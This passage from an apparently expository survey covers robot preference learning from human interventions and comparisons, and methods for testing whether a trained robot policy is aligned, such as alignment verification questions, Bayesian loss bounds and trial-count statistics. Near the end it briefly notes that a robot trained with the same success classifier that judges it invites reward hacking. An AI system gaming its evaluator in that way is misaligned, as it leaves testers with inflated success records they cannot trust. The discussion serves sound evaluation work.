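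Jiang and colleagues tested PHIL on four physical tasks, including folding a towel and putting a carrot in a pot, with five correction episodes for each condition. For a diffusion policy, which generates movements by gradually removing random noise, average success was 70.3% with PHIL and 44.0% with HG-DAgger. For X-VLA, a larger pretrained model, it was 76.9% with PHIL and 57.8% with HG-DAgger. The two methods differed in both the timing of the corrections and the training objective. In a separate comparison, early corrections led to about a tenth as many unnecessary recovery movements as late ones.

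### Preference training for large robot models

X-VLA is a vision-language-action (VLA) model, a large network that takes camera images and an instruction such as "fold the shorts" and outputs movements. Developers usually train such a model on demonstrations of many tasks and then fine-tune it for a particular one.

Direct preference optimisation, the language-model method described earlier, needs two answers to the same prompt. Xia, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization* that a robot cannot easily make a second attempt from the same position, because its first attempt moves the objects. Their method, HAPO, therefore labels single actions. The robot's actions in the ten steps before an operator takes over count as undesirable, while its other actions and the operator's corrections count as desirable. Training makes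 desirable actions more likely than they were under the starting model and undesirable ones less likely. The ten-step rule is only a guess at when the mistake began. If the operator reacted within three steps, the first seven actions may have been fine.

HAPO also adapts a training method designed for words to robot movements. The model that Xia and colleagues use, OpenVLA, chooses each movement from a list of discrete values, much as a language model chooses a word. Standard training treats a value that would put the arm slightly off target as no better than one that would send it far away. HAPO instead measures the error in the movement itself. It gives more weight to desirable actions that are far from what the model predicts and to undesirable actions that are close to it. People supplied the interventions, but the main comparison took place in a simulator, RoboMimic, with 50 intervention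 runs per task. Xia and colleagues then tried the method on a physical packing task.

Some "preference" training involves no person at all. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *SmoothVLA*, use a formula that favours smooth movement, and test it in a simulator called LIBERO. They first found that OpenVLA moved less smoothly after reinforcement learning on task success alone than after imitating demonstrations. Its average jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, was 0.402 m/s³ instead of 0.374. Their reward for a successful run is

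1 − 0.2 × average jerk.

At those two levels of jerk, the rewards are 0.920 and 0.925. This small difference matters because the training algorithm compares the rewards for a group of attempts at the same task and rescales the differences. If every attempt succeeds, it reinforces the smoothest ones most. SmoothVLA's movements were 13.8% smoother than those from standard reinforcement learning. The score does not measure anyone's opinion, though many people probably prefer smooth movement.

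### Criteria in people's own words

Annotators can find it hard to judge which of two robot runs is better overall, for example when one robot picks up a piece of toast with its gripper, which is unhygienic, and another uses the spatula but drops the toast. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) let annotators name criteria, such as hygiene or speed, and choose the better run on each criterion.

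A single reward network learns from all of these answers. It takes the video of a run and the name of a criterion and outputs a score. Training uses the Bradley-Terry formula separately for each criterion. Because the network receives the name as text, it can learn that "fast" and "speed" mean much the same thing.

In the next stage, Torne and colleagues fine-tune a VLA model called π0.5 to imitate every recorded run, good or bad, with the run's scores added to the instruction. For example, an instruction might be to put the toast on the plate with a speed of 0.5 and a hygiene of −2.1, where 0 is the average in the data. After training, the user asks for high scores. Because the policy learns by imitation rather than by maximising the scores, it has less freedom to exploit errors in the reward network. But the user has to choose scores that the data can support, and Torne and colleagues leave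 automating this choice to future work.

They tested the method on a Franka arm, with 20 runs per method on each task:

| Method | Set the table | Plate toast | Fold shorts | Cube in chosen bowl | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeform Preference Learning | 94% | 70% | 55% | 81% | 75% |
| One overall preference, with extra comparisons | 77% | 10% | 30% | 19% | 34% |
| Imitation of demonstrations and successful runs | 65% | 30% | 25% | 29% | 37% |
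| Imitation of demonstrations | 68% | 15% | 10% | 33% | 31% |

The second row is a demanding comparison because its annotators gave only one answer per pair but judged many more pairs to compensate. For the toast task, they judged 1,492 pairs, while Freeform Preference Learning used about 1,480 answers on 295 pairs.

The last task exaggerates the advantage. The experimenters used the scores to tell the robot which of three bowls to put a cube in. The imitation policies could not receive this instruction, so they would be right about a third of the time by chance. Without this task, the lead over the next best method is 33 points instead of 38.

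The feedback was also less free than the method's name suggests. According to the paper's appendix, annotators invented criteria for the toast task, using 41 different labels, but chose from a fixed list for the other three tasks. One of these was folding, for which the paper elsewhere describes the feedback as freeform. The paper does not give the number of annotators, but according to its contributions note, three authors worked on the physical experiments, including the collection of preferences.

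A simulated test examined whether the policy could combine qualities that never occurred together in the demonstrations. The demonstrations showed a robot placing a nut on a left peg quickly or slowly, but on a right peg only slowly. When asked to place the nut on the right peg quickly, the trained policy took about 253 time steps, while policies trained on one overall preference took more than 390.

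### Completing a task and doing it as someone prefers

Most of these scores are success rates, which don't measure whether the operator liked how the robot worked. The cube task instead measures whether the robot responds to a request. In the table-setting task, Torne and colleagues also counted errors in how formal the setting was, and these fell to zero over successive rounds of feedback.

| System | Who or what supplied the preferences | Where the main results come from | What the main score measures |
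|---|---|---|---|
| OHP-RL and PACT | Operators who took control | Physical arms | Task success |
| PHIL | Operators who previewed the robot's plan | Physical arm | Task success |
| HAPO | Operators who took control | Simulation, plus one physical task | Task success |
| SmoothVLA | A formula for jerk | Simulation | Task success and smoothness |
| Freeform Preference Learning | Annotators who compared videos | Physical arm, plus simulation | Task success, and response to requests on one task |

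A direct test of whether a robot follows a person's preferences is to change the preferences while keeping the task the same. Karnan (2024), in *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences*, did this outdoors with a walking robot. In one trial, the operator preferred pavement to grass and grass to bushes. In another trial at the same place, the operator ranked pavement and grass equally. The robot followed both rankings without any retraining of the network that recognised terrain. Karnan also measured the share of the robot's path that matched the operator's preferences.

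Moletta and colleagues applied the same idea to folding clothes. They defined three folding styles for each of three garment tasks and gave points only for steps that matched the requested style. Each preference policy started from a policy trained on one style, then learned from 60 demonstrations of the preferred style and 60 of the remaining one. Their method, RKO, averaged 0.69 over the nine combinations, compared with 0.56 for a standard diffusion policy trained only on the preferred demonstrations. RKO scored higher in all nine, but each score comes from only ten runs, and the results varied a lot between runs. The experimenters chose which styles counted as liked or disliked, so the study shows that a robot can learn a given style but does not test whether it can discover what a particular person likes.

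*LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) is a larger benchmark for behaviour suited to individual people, entirely in simulation. It has 312 tasks and 37 preferences of three types. Motion preferences concern the path, such as keeping away from the stove. Skill preferences concern technique, such as holding a mug by its handle. User profiles affect the choice of object or place, so a robot working for someone who likes to protect table surfaces should put the mug on a coaster.

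In the main tests, the robot receives the preference in words along with the task. The benchmark reports a success rate, which measures how often the robot completes the task, and a satisfaction score. For the satisfaction score, each run receives 0, 1/4, 3/4 or 1 according to how well it met the preference, and a run that fails the task receives 0. The table gives the results for π0.5 before and after fine-tuning on demonstrations that followed the preferences.

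| Type of preference | Success before | Satisfaction before | Success after | Satisfaction after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | 97.5% | 24.4% | 90.0% | 85.4% |
| Skill | 100% | 25.0% | 78.9% | 76.7% |
| User profile | 19.1% | 19.1% | 86.7% | 85.2% |

Before fine-tuning, the robot could complete nearly every motion and skill task while largely ignoring the preference. Its satisfaction scores on these tasks were exactly a quarter of its success rates, which is consistent with every successful run scoring 1/4. Fine-tuning on skill preferences made the robot complete fewer tasks but satisfy the preference far more often, so anyone who looked only at success would have concluded that it made the robot worse.

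The learned preferences did not transfer well. When the same tasks and preferences appeared in a new layout, overall success was 37% and satisfaction 28%. After learning two preferences separately, the robot satisfied both together only 25% of the time. When a preference conflicted with the task, the robot completed the task in 33% of runs, followed the preference in 29% and did neither in 38%.

Training on a mixture of ordinary and preference demonstrations helped when the robot had to infer the preference from context. For example, a robot told that a mug has just come out of the microwave should infer that it needs to use the handle. Mixed training raised satisfaction on such instructions from 43% to 70%, but lowered it on ordinary motion preferences from 85% to 66%.

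LIBERO-PeRM measures whether a robot follows preferences that the benchmark's designers wrote and a program can score. The 15 people in its survey rated how plausible the preferences were (8.35 out of 10) and how human-like the demonstrations looked (9.11), but they did not judge the trained policies. The benchmark also leaves out preferences that a robot would have to infer from living with someone.

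### Guarantees on hardware

OHP-RL and Freeform Preference Learning offer no theorems. PACT proves that the preference part of its update has a bounded gradient however predictable the policy becomes, whereas the usual formula, based on the logarithm of action probabilities, can produce unbounded gradients. This theorem concerns only numerical stability, and a stable update can still lead to a poor policy. Moletta and colleagues expect RKO to converge, by analogy with a result for direct preference optimisation in a simplified setting.

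*Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) comes closer to a guarantee of good behaviour. Its method applies each correction to the next L predicted states as well as the current one, which teaches the robot about dangers it has not yet reached. A larger L covers more risky states but produces more wrong labels. If the delivery robot drifts towards a wall on its right, "steer left" is good advice for the next few steps but may be bad after the corner. Cai and colleagues prove a bound on the gap from the optimal policy, and the bound depends on this balance. The method assumes that the robot would repeat its action and the person would repeat their correction throughout the L steps. Jiang and colleagues note that the experiments used simulated driving and manipulation.

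The guarantees from earlier sections rely on conditions that are hard to meet on hardware. Xu and colleagues' simpler algorithm requires resets to any state, and most of the theorems assume that the agent observes the full state. Mo and colleagues acknowledge that their robot doesn't observe the full state. They treat its camera images and sensor readings as if they were the state, but two sandbags that look the same on camera can behave differently when lifted.

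Interventions break further assumptions. In these datasets the person's action is always labelled as preferred, so there is no error rate for estimating the strength of a preference under the Bradley-Terry model. Ren and Xie's more favourable bound requires both runs in a pair to come from one policy that depends only on the current state. With interventions, the rejected action comes from the robot and the preferred one from a person, who may have decided to take over because of something that happened several seconds earlier.

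A careful operator also limits the data's coverage by stopping many of the uncertain actions that an optimistic planner such as UBP2 needs to try. The data then contain little about what happens after the point where the operator usually steps in. This does little harm while the operator is present, but once the robot works alone, a small error can carry it past that point, into states where it has no experience of its own and no correction to follow.

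## Testing whether a trained agent is aligned

A robot has to be checked before it works alone, but nobody can watch it in every situation it might meet. Brown and colleagues therefore look for a short list of test questions that a tester can write once and then give to any robot. They define a good test as one that keeps the chances of passing a misaligned robot and of failing an aligned one below stated limits.

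### The rewards that count as aligned

In the simplest version, the tester can write down the true reward R as a weighted sum of features, such as whether the floor is wet. The robot has its own weights for the same features. It is rational, here meaning that it takes only actions that maximise its own return.

An aligned robot's reward weights can differ from the tester's, since many rewards lead to the same behaviour. Brown and colleagues define the aligned reward set for the tester's reward R as all rewards R′ for which every optimal policy under R′ is also optimal under R. This excludes a reward of zero everywhere, because it makes every policy optimal, including those that are not optimal under R.

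To check a robot's weights w′, the tester takes a state s, a best action a and a worse action b. Φ(s, a) is the list of expected feature totals, with discounting, if the robot takes a and then follows the tester's best policy. The weights must satisfy

w′ · (Φ(s, a) − Φ(s, b)) > 0.

Each such inequality defines a half-space, the set of weights on one side of a flat boundary. The tester writes one inequality for every combination of state, best action and worse action, then deletes those that the others imply. If the robot's weights satisfy the remaining inequalities, any departure from the tester's best actions lowers the robot's own return. A rational robot will therefore take only those actions, so it is exactly aligned.

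An aligned robot can still fail this check. Suppose a building has two equally good dry corridors, and the robot ranks the first above the wet corridor but the second below the wet one. It always takes the first dry corridor, so it is aligned, but its weights violate the inequality for the second.

The main theorem of Brown and colleagues covers four ways of getting the information, for a rational robot that shares k linear features with the tester:

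| What the tester can ask about | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| The robot's weights | 1 |
| Its reward in chosen states | At most k |
| Its values for states and actions | At most k(d + 1), if an action can lead to at most d states |
| Its preferences between trajectories | A number that grows only logarithmically with the precision required |

### Two questions on an island

One example is a grid with a green goal, white land and blue water. The tester's reward is 50 for green, −1 for white and −50 for blue. Two preference questions are enough to test any rational robot. One checks whether the robot would rather reach the goal than visit more white cells, and the other checks whether it would rather visit white cells than blue ones.

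To work through the check by hand, suppose that the better path in question 1 enters the green cell, while the other path crosses three more white cells instead. In question 2, the better path crosses two extra white cells to avoid one blue cell. Without discounting, the robot passes if

w_green − 3 × w_white > 0 and 2 × w_white − w_blue > 0.

| Weights for green, white and blue | Question 1 | Question 2 | Result |
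|---|---|---|---|
| Tester: 50, −1, −50 | 53 | 48 | – |
| Robot A: 10, −2, −20 | 16 | 16 | Passes |
| Robot B: 50, −1, −1.5 | 53 | −0.5 | Fails |

Robot B's weights are closer to the tester's on two of the three features, and they give water a lower reward than land. But that reward isn't low enough to make the robot walk around the water.

The proof assumes that the robot's answers and actions come from the same reward. In a system such as PEBBLE, a reward network scores clips and a separate policy network acts. Testing the reward network with the two questions would show whether the learned reward is acceptable, but the policy could still walk into the water because its training stopped too early. Shared features are also a strong assumption. Brown and colleagues reply that a neural network can learn the features and that a test based on an approximate reward may still be useful, but such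 a test would no longer have the guarantee.

### Why single actions cannot prove alignment

Often the tester can only put the robot in a state and see what it does. Brown and colleagues prove that no finite number of such observations can establish exact alignment, because a policy may choose its actions at random. If a delivery robot wrongly takes the wet corridor 1% of the time, it has a 37% chance of choosing correctly 100 times in a row. Its chance of choosing correctly 1,000 times in a row is about 0.004%, which may be small enough in practice but is not zero. A tester who could read the robot's action probabilities in every state of a small grid would not have this problem.

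Tests based on actions can still catch many misaligned agents, but their accuracy and the number of questions they need depend on which states are tested. Brown and colleagues compared three ways of choosing states on random grids, with 50 misaligned agents. Asking wherever a wrong action would lose a lot of reward led to many redundant questions, and the number grew with the grid even when the reward was no more complex. Asking only at the states used to derive the half-space inequalities took few questions but missed some misaligned agents. Asking along a few informative paths was nearly always accurate and took more questions than the second method but fewer than the first.

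### A test in two artificial environments

A robot that passes an alignment test in one building may fail in another. Brown and colleagues prove that two specially built environments are enough to test whether a rational robot is aligned in every environment with the same states and true reward.

In both environments, the robot can either stay where it is forever or gamble. The gamble sends it to the tester's favourite state with some probability and otherwise to the tester's least favourite. Suppose the tester rates a state at 0.4 on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and the permitted error is 0.05. The gamble succeeds with probability 0.35 in the first environment, where the robot should stay, and 0.45 in the second, where it should gamble. A robot that chooses correctly in both must rate the state between 0.35 and 0.45. If it passes this test for every state, its reward is close to the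 tester's everywhere.

To run this test, the tester needs the unusual power to build any transitions, including a jump from any state to any other, and must know the true reward of every state. The robot must work out an optimal policy for each new environment, and the tester must be able to read the whole policy. A complete policy counts as the answer to one question in the theorem, so with 100 states the two answers contain 196 separate choices. To guarantee a loss of at most ε, the proof sets the permitted error to ε(1 − γ)/2, where γ is the discount factor. An error of 0.05 therefore guarantees a loss of at most 1 when γ is 0.9, but at most 10 when γ is 0.99.

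Nobody can build such an environment for a physical robot, but a tester could build one in a simulator for a planner that accepts new transition probabilities.

### Results on simulated driving

Because most people can't write down their reward, Brown and colleagues first estimate it from comparisons the person makes. They then keep only the questions whose two trajectories differ by at least epsilon in estimated value, so that a robot doesn't fail the test over a small error, and remove any that are redundant.

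This was tried on a simulated driving task, with a scripted teacher giving between 10 and 100 answers. The best tests classified candidate rewards with 100% accuracy, and one of these needed only six of the original 100 questions. Additional answers beyond 50 made little difference.

In this experiment, a candidate reward counted as truly aligned if it agreed with the hidden reward on all suitable questions from a pool of more than 1,000. The result therefore shows that six questions can replace a very long questionnaire, but not that a car trained on a reward that passes the test would be epsilon-value-aligned.

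In a pilot with human preferences, the best accuracy was 72%, on a set chosen so that about half the candidates were aligned. Human error is one possible reason for the drop, and removing questions with small differences did at first reduce the number of aligned candidates that failed. But the researchers also changed how they labelled candidates as aligned. They computed one good trajectory for each candidate reward and counted the reward as aligned if the driving looked reasonable. They acknowledge that this cannot reveal bad behaviour in states that a reasonable driver rarely reaches, so some of the test's apparent mistakes may be labelling errors.

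The test may also have been too strict. Many of its questions compared two poor trajectories, and an agent can rank those wrongly and still drive well. Finally, the researchers judged the trajectories themselves, and their preferences may not have been a weighted sum of the simulator's features. To separate these causes, someone would have to score the same candidates by both methods and ask the same people each question twice.

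### A bound on the loss when the reward is unknown

A pass or fail is less informative than an estimate of how much a policy might lose. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, calculate such an estimate from demonstrations:

1. Draw many possible rewards, favouring those that explain the demonstrations well. This requires a prior, which is a probability distribution over rewards before seeing any data, and a model of the demonstrator. They use the Boltzmann-rational model.
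2. For each sampled reward, calculate the policy's loss, which is the best possible return minus the policy's own.
3. Sort the losses and report one near the top.

With 1,000 samples, the 950th smallest loss is a direct estimate of the level that the loss stays below with 95% probability. Since that estimate could be too low by chance, the algorithm moves a little further up the list. For N samples and a quantile α, it reports the loss at position

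Nα + 1.645 × √(Nα(1 − α)) − 1/2, rounded up,

which is the 961st here. The steps would work equally well with rewards sampled from a distribution fitted to comparisons.

A high quantile leaves out the worst cases. If the policy's loss is 0 under 970 of the sampled rewards and 50 under the other 30, the reported bound is 0. Brown and Niekum mention an alternative, conditional value at risk, which averages the worst 5% of losses and would give 30 here. Their loss is also an average over starting states, so a low bound does not show that the policy is epsilon-value-aligned.

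In tests on 200 random nine-by-nine grids, the method's 95% bound was at least as high as the true loss in 98% of trials. The bound exceeded the true loss by an average of 0.94 with one demonstration and 0.13 with nine. An earlier theoretical bound would have needed 23,146 demonstrations to do as well as the new method did with one. With nine demonstrations, the earlier bound was too high by 47.5, even though rewards were scaled so that no policy in these grids could lose more than 10.

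The new bound also ranked three driving policies correctly after one demonstration of safe driving. It gave 0.85 for a careful driver, 1.09 for one that ignored other cars and 2.44 for one that tried to hit them. A simpler method compared how often each policy and the demonstrator used each lane or had a collision. It ranked the careful driver last because that driver preferred the right lane.

### Deciding when there are enough demonstrations

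A robot can also use this calculation to decide when to stop asking for demonstrations. In *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Trinh, Chen and Brown (2024) divide the loss by that of a random policy to make it easier to interpret. If the best return is 3, a random policy's return is −7 and the robot's is 2, the normalised loss is (3 − 2)/(3 − (−7)) = 1/10. The robot asks for more demonstrations until its upper bound on this number falls below a threshold the person chooses.

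In two simulated tasks with a finite set of states, the robot was almost always right about whether it had enough demonstrations, for every threshold between 0.1 and 0.5. It also needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations than a robot that set some aside to check its predictions. Stopping when the learned policy no longer changed often required fewer demonstrations but was much less accurate. A policy may stop changing simply because the last few demonstrations contained the same information.

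Earlier theorems offer little help with this decision. For a threshold of 0.1, they require between 1.6 and 3.7 million demonstrations.

Trinh and colleagues also ran a study with 11 people, who taught the robot a grid task and a driving task with the threshold set at 0.3. The robot stopped after seeing demonstrations in 22% of the grid's states and 25% of the driving task's, while the other two stopping rules needed between 45% and 69%. Participants gave the final policy 4.3 and 4.2 out of 5 for how well it matched their intentions. These ratings were higher than those for the other rules, but not significantly.

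### How a wrong model undermines the bound

The bound is a probability statement about rewards that the algorithm treats as possible, so it can fail if the prior or the model of the person is wrong.

The estimated loss from a robot's choice depends heavily on how reliable the demonstrator is assumed to be. If a courier takes the dry corridor on eight days out of ten, the odds are 4 to 1, and the Boltzmann-rational model implies that the dry corridor is better by ln(4)/c, where c is the assumed reliability. The estimated loss for a robot that takes the wet corridor is about 1.39 if c is 1, but only 0.03 if c is 50, because such a reliable courier would take the wet corridor this often only if the two routes were almost equally good.

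Brown and Niekum found this effect in their grids. When the demonstrator acted at random 20% of the time and the algorithm assumed c = 50, the bound was often below the true loss. Values of c above 1 and up to 10 gave accurate bounds. In simulations by Trinh and colleagues, the robot wrongly decided that it had seen enough demonstrations in fewer than 5% of cases, as long as no more than about 20% of the demonstrations were suboptimal. Participants in their user study stayed below that level, with 14% suboptimal demonstrations in the grid and 8% in driving.

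A missing feature is harder to notice. If the feature list omits water, every sampled reward is the same for a wet parcel as for a dry one. The wet route then scores best under all of them, and the algorithm reports zero loss for a robot that actually loses 2 on each delivery. More demonstrations would not correct this, because they reduce uncertainty about the listed features, which usually shrinks the bound while the true loss stays the same. Both studies assume that the robot and the person share all the relevant features, and Brown and Niekum tested only a uniform prior.

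A builder can recalculate the bound with a lower reliability and a different prior. If the bound rises sharply, it depends more on the assumptions than on the demonstrations.

### Counting successes

The simplest test is to run the robot repeatedly and count its failures. This doesn't require a model of the person or access to the robot's reward. If the robot's true success rate is r, the chance of n successes in a row is rⁿ. *Computation of Reliability Statistics for Success-Failure Experiments* (Joshi, 2023) uses this formula to find the lowest success rate compatible with a perfect record. A robot with a success rate of 86% has about a 5% chance of succeeding in all 20 of 20 runs, so a perfect record over 20 runs supports a rate above 86% at 95% confidence. With one failure in 20 runs, the lower bound drops to 78%.

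For the same record, *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives 83.2%. Both figures are correct, but the survey uses a two-sided interval, which leaves half of the 5% for errors in the other direction.

To show with 95% confidence that its success rate is at least 99%, the robot needs 299 trials without a failure, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. If it fails once, the tester cannot keep adding trials until the result passes. A plan that allowed for one failure from the start would have needed 473 trials. Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024), in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, advise testers to write down the number of trials and how they will choose starting positions before they begin. The calculation requires that no trial affects another and that conditions stay the same, including details such as the lighting, which can change between trials as the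 sun sets.

Comparing two robot policies takes more trials than most studies run. According to *Physical AI*, distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 trials of each policy at the usual error rates. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) reports that with 20 trials each, a policy that leads by 18 points still has more than a 10% chance of being the worse one.

Simulated trials can reduce the number of physical trials needed if they predict the physical results. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) combines a few physical trials with many simulated ones to calculate a confidence interval for the real success rate. The tester runs some trials in both settings and uses the average difference to correct the simulated result. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* reports that pairing trials this way saves at most about a quarter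 of the physical ones, and none if the simulated and real outcomes are unrelated.

### What counts as a success, and who decides

These figures hold only for the tester's definition of success and the conditions of the test. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) trained 12 policies for simulated robots and ran each one 10,000 times. It required a failure rate of at most 5%, with 90% confidence. Nine policies met this standard when only failing to complete the task counted as a failure, but only two did when breaking a safety limit also counted. One simulated car completed its task every time but broke the safety limit in 19.5% of runs.

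They then added noise to the tests. One of the two passing policies, which steered a simple robot towards a goal past hazards, failed in 2.9% of runs without noise. Random errors in the robot's movements barely changed that rate, but adding the same level of noise to its sensors as well raised it to 68%. The results of ten thousand runs without noise did not predict this, because the confidence calculation assumes that future runs take place under the same conditions.

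Someone also has to judge each trial, and with hundreds of trials, a builder may want to use a program instead, such as an image classifier that recognises a completed task. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 ways of judging robot behaviour and finds that the cheaper and faster ones tend to be less trustworthy. Suppose a robot fails in 5% of trials and the classifier misses four out of five failures. The recorded failure rate would be 1%, and the robot would have about a 5% chance of completing 299 trials without a recorded failure. With a perfect judge, that chance would be about one in five million.

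The risk is greatest if the builder trained the robot with the same classifier, because this invites reward hacking. Wan and colleagues suggest rescoring the robot's apparent successes with several judges that were not used to train it, and reporting how many they reject.

### The order of testing

It makes sense to start with tests that need no movement, since they can reject a bad robot before it breaks anything. The Bayesian bound comes first because it shows whether the builder has collected enough feedback. Preference questions then check the learned reward, and questions about actions check whether the policy follows it. Simulated trials with noise come next, and physical trials last.

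| Test, in order | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|
| Bayesian bound on the loss | Missing features, a wrong model of the person, and the rarest large losses |
| Preference questions | Whether the policy acts on the reward that gave the answers |
| Actions in chosen states | Other states, and actions that the robot takes only occasionally |
| Simulated trials with noise | Anything that the simulator leaves out |
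| Physical trials | New conditions, failures too rare to appear, and wishes that the definition of success omits |

A robot that fails at any stage goes back for more training, probably on the cases it got wrong. Those cases are then no use as a test, because the robot may have learned only the right answers to them. The tester should therefore withhold some questions and physical set-ups from the people who train the robot, and restart the count of trials after every change to the policy.
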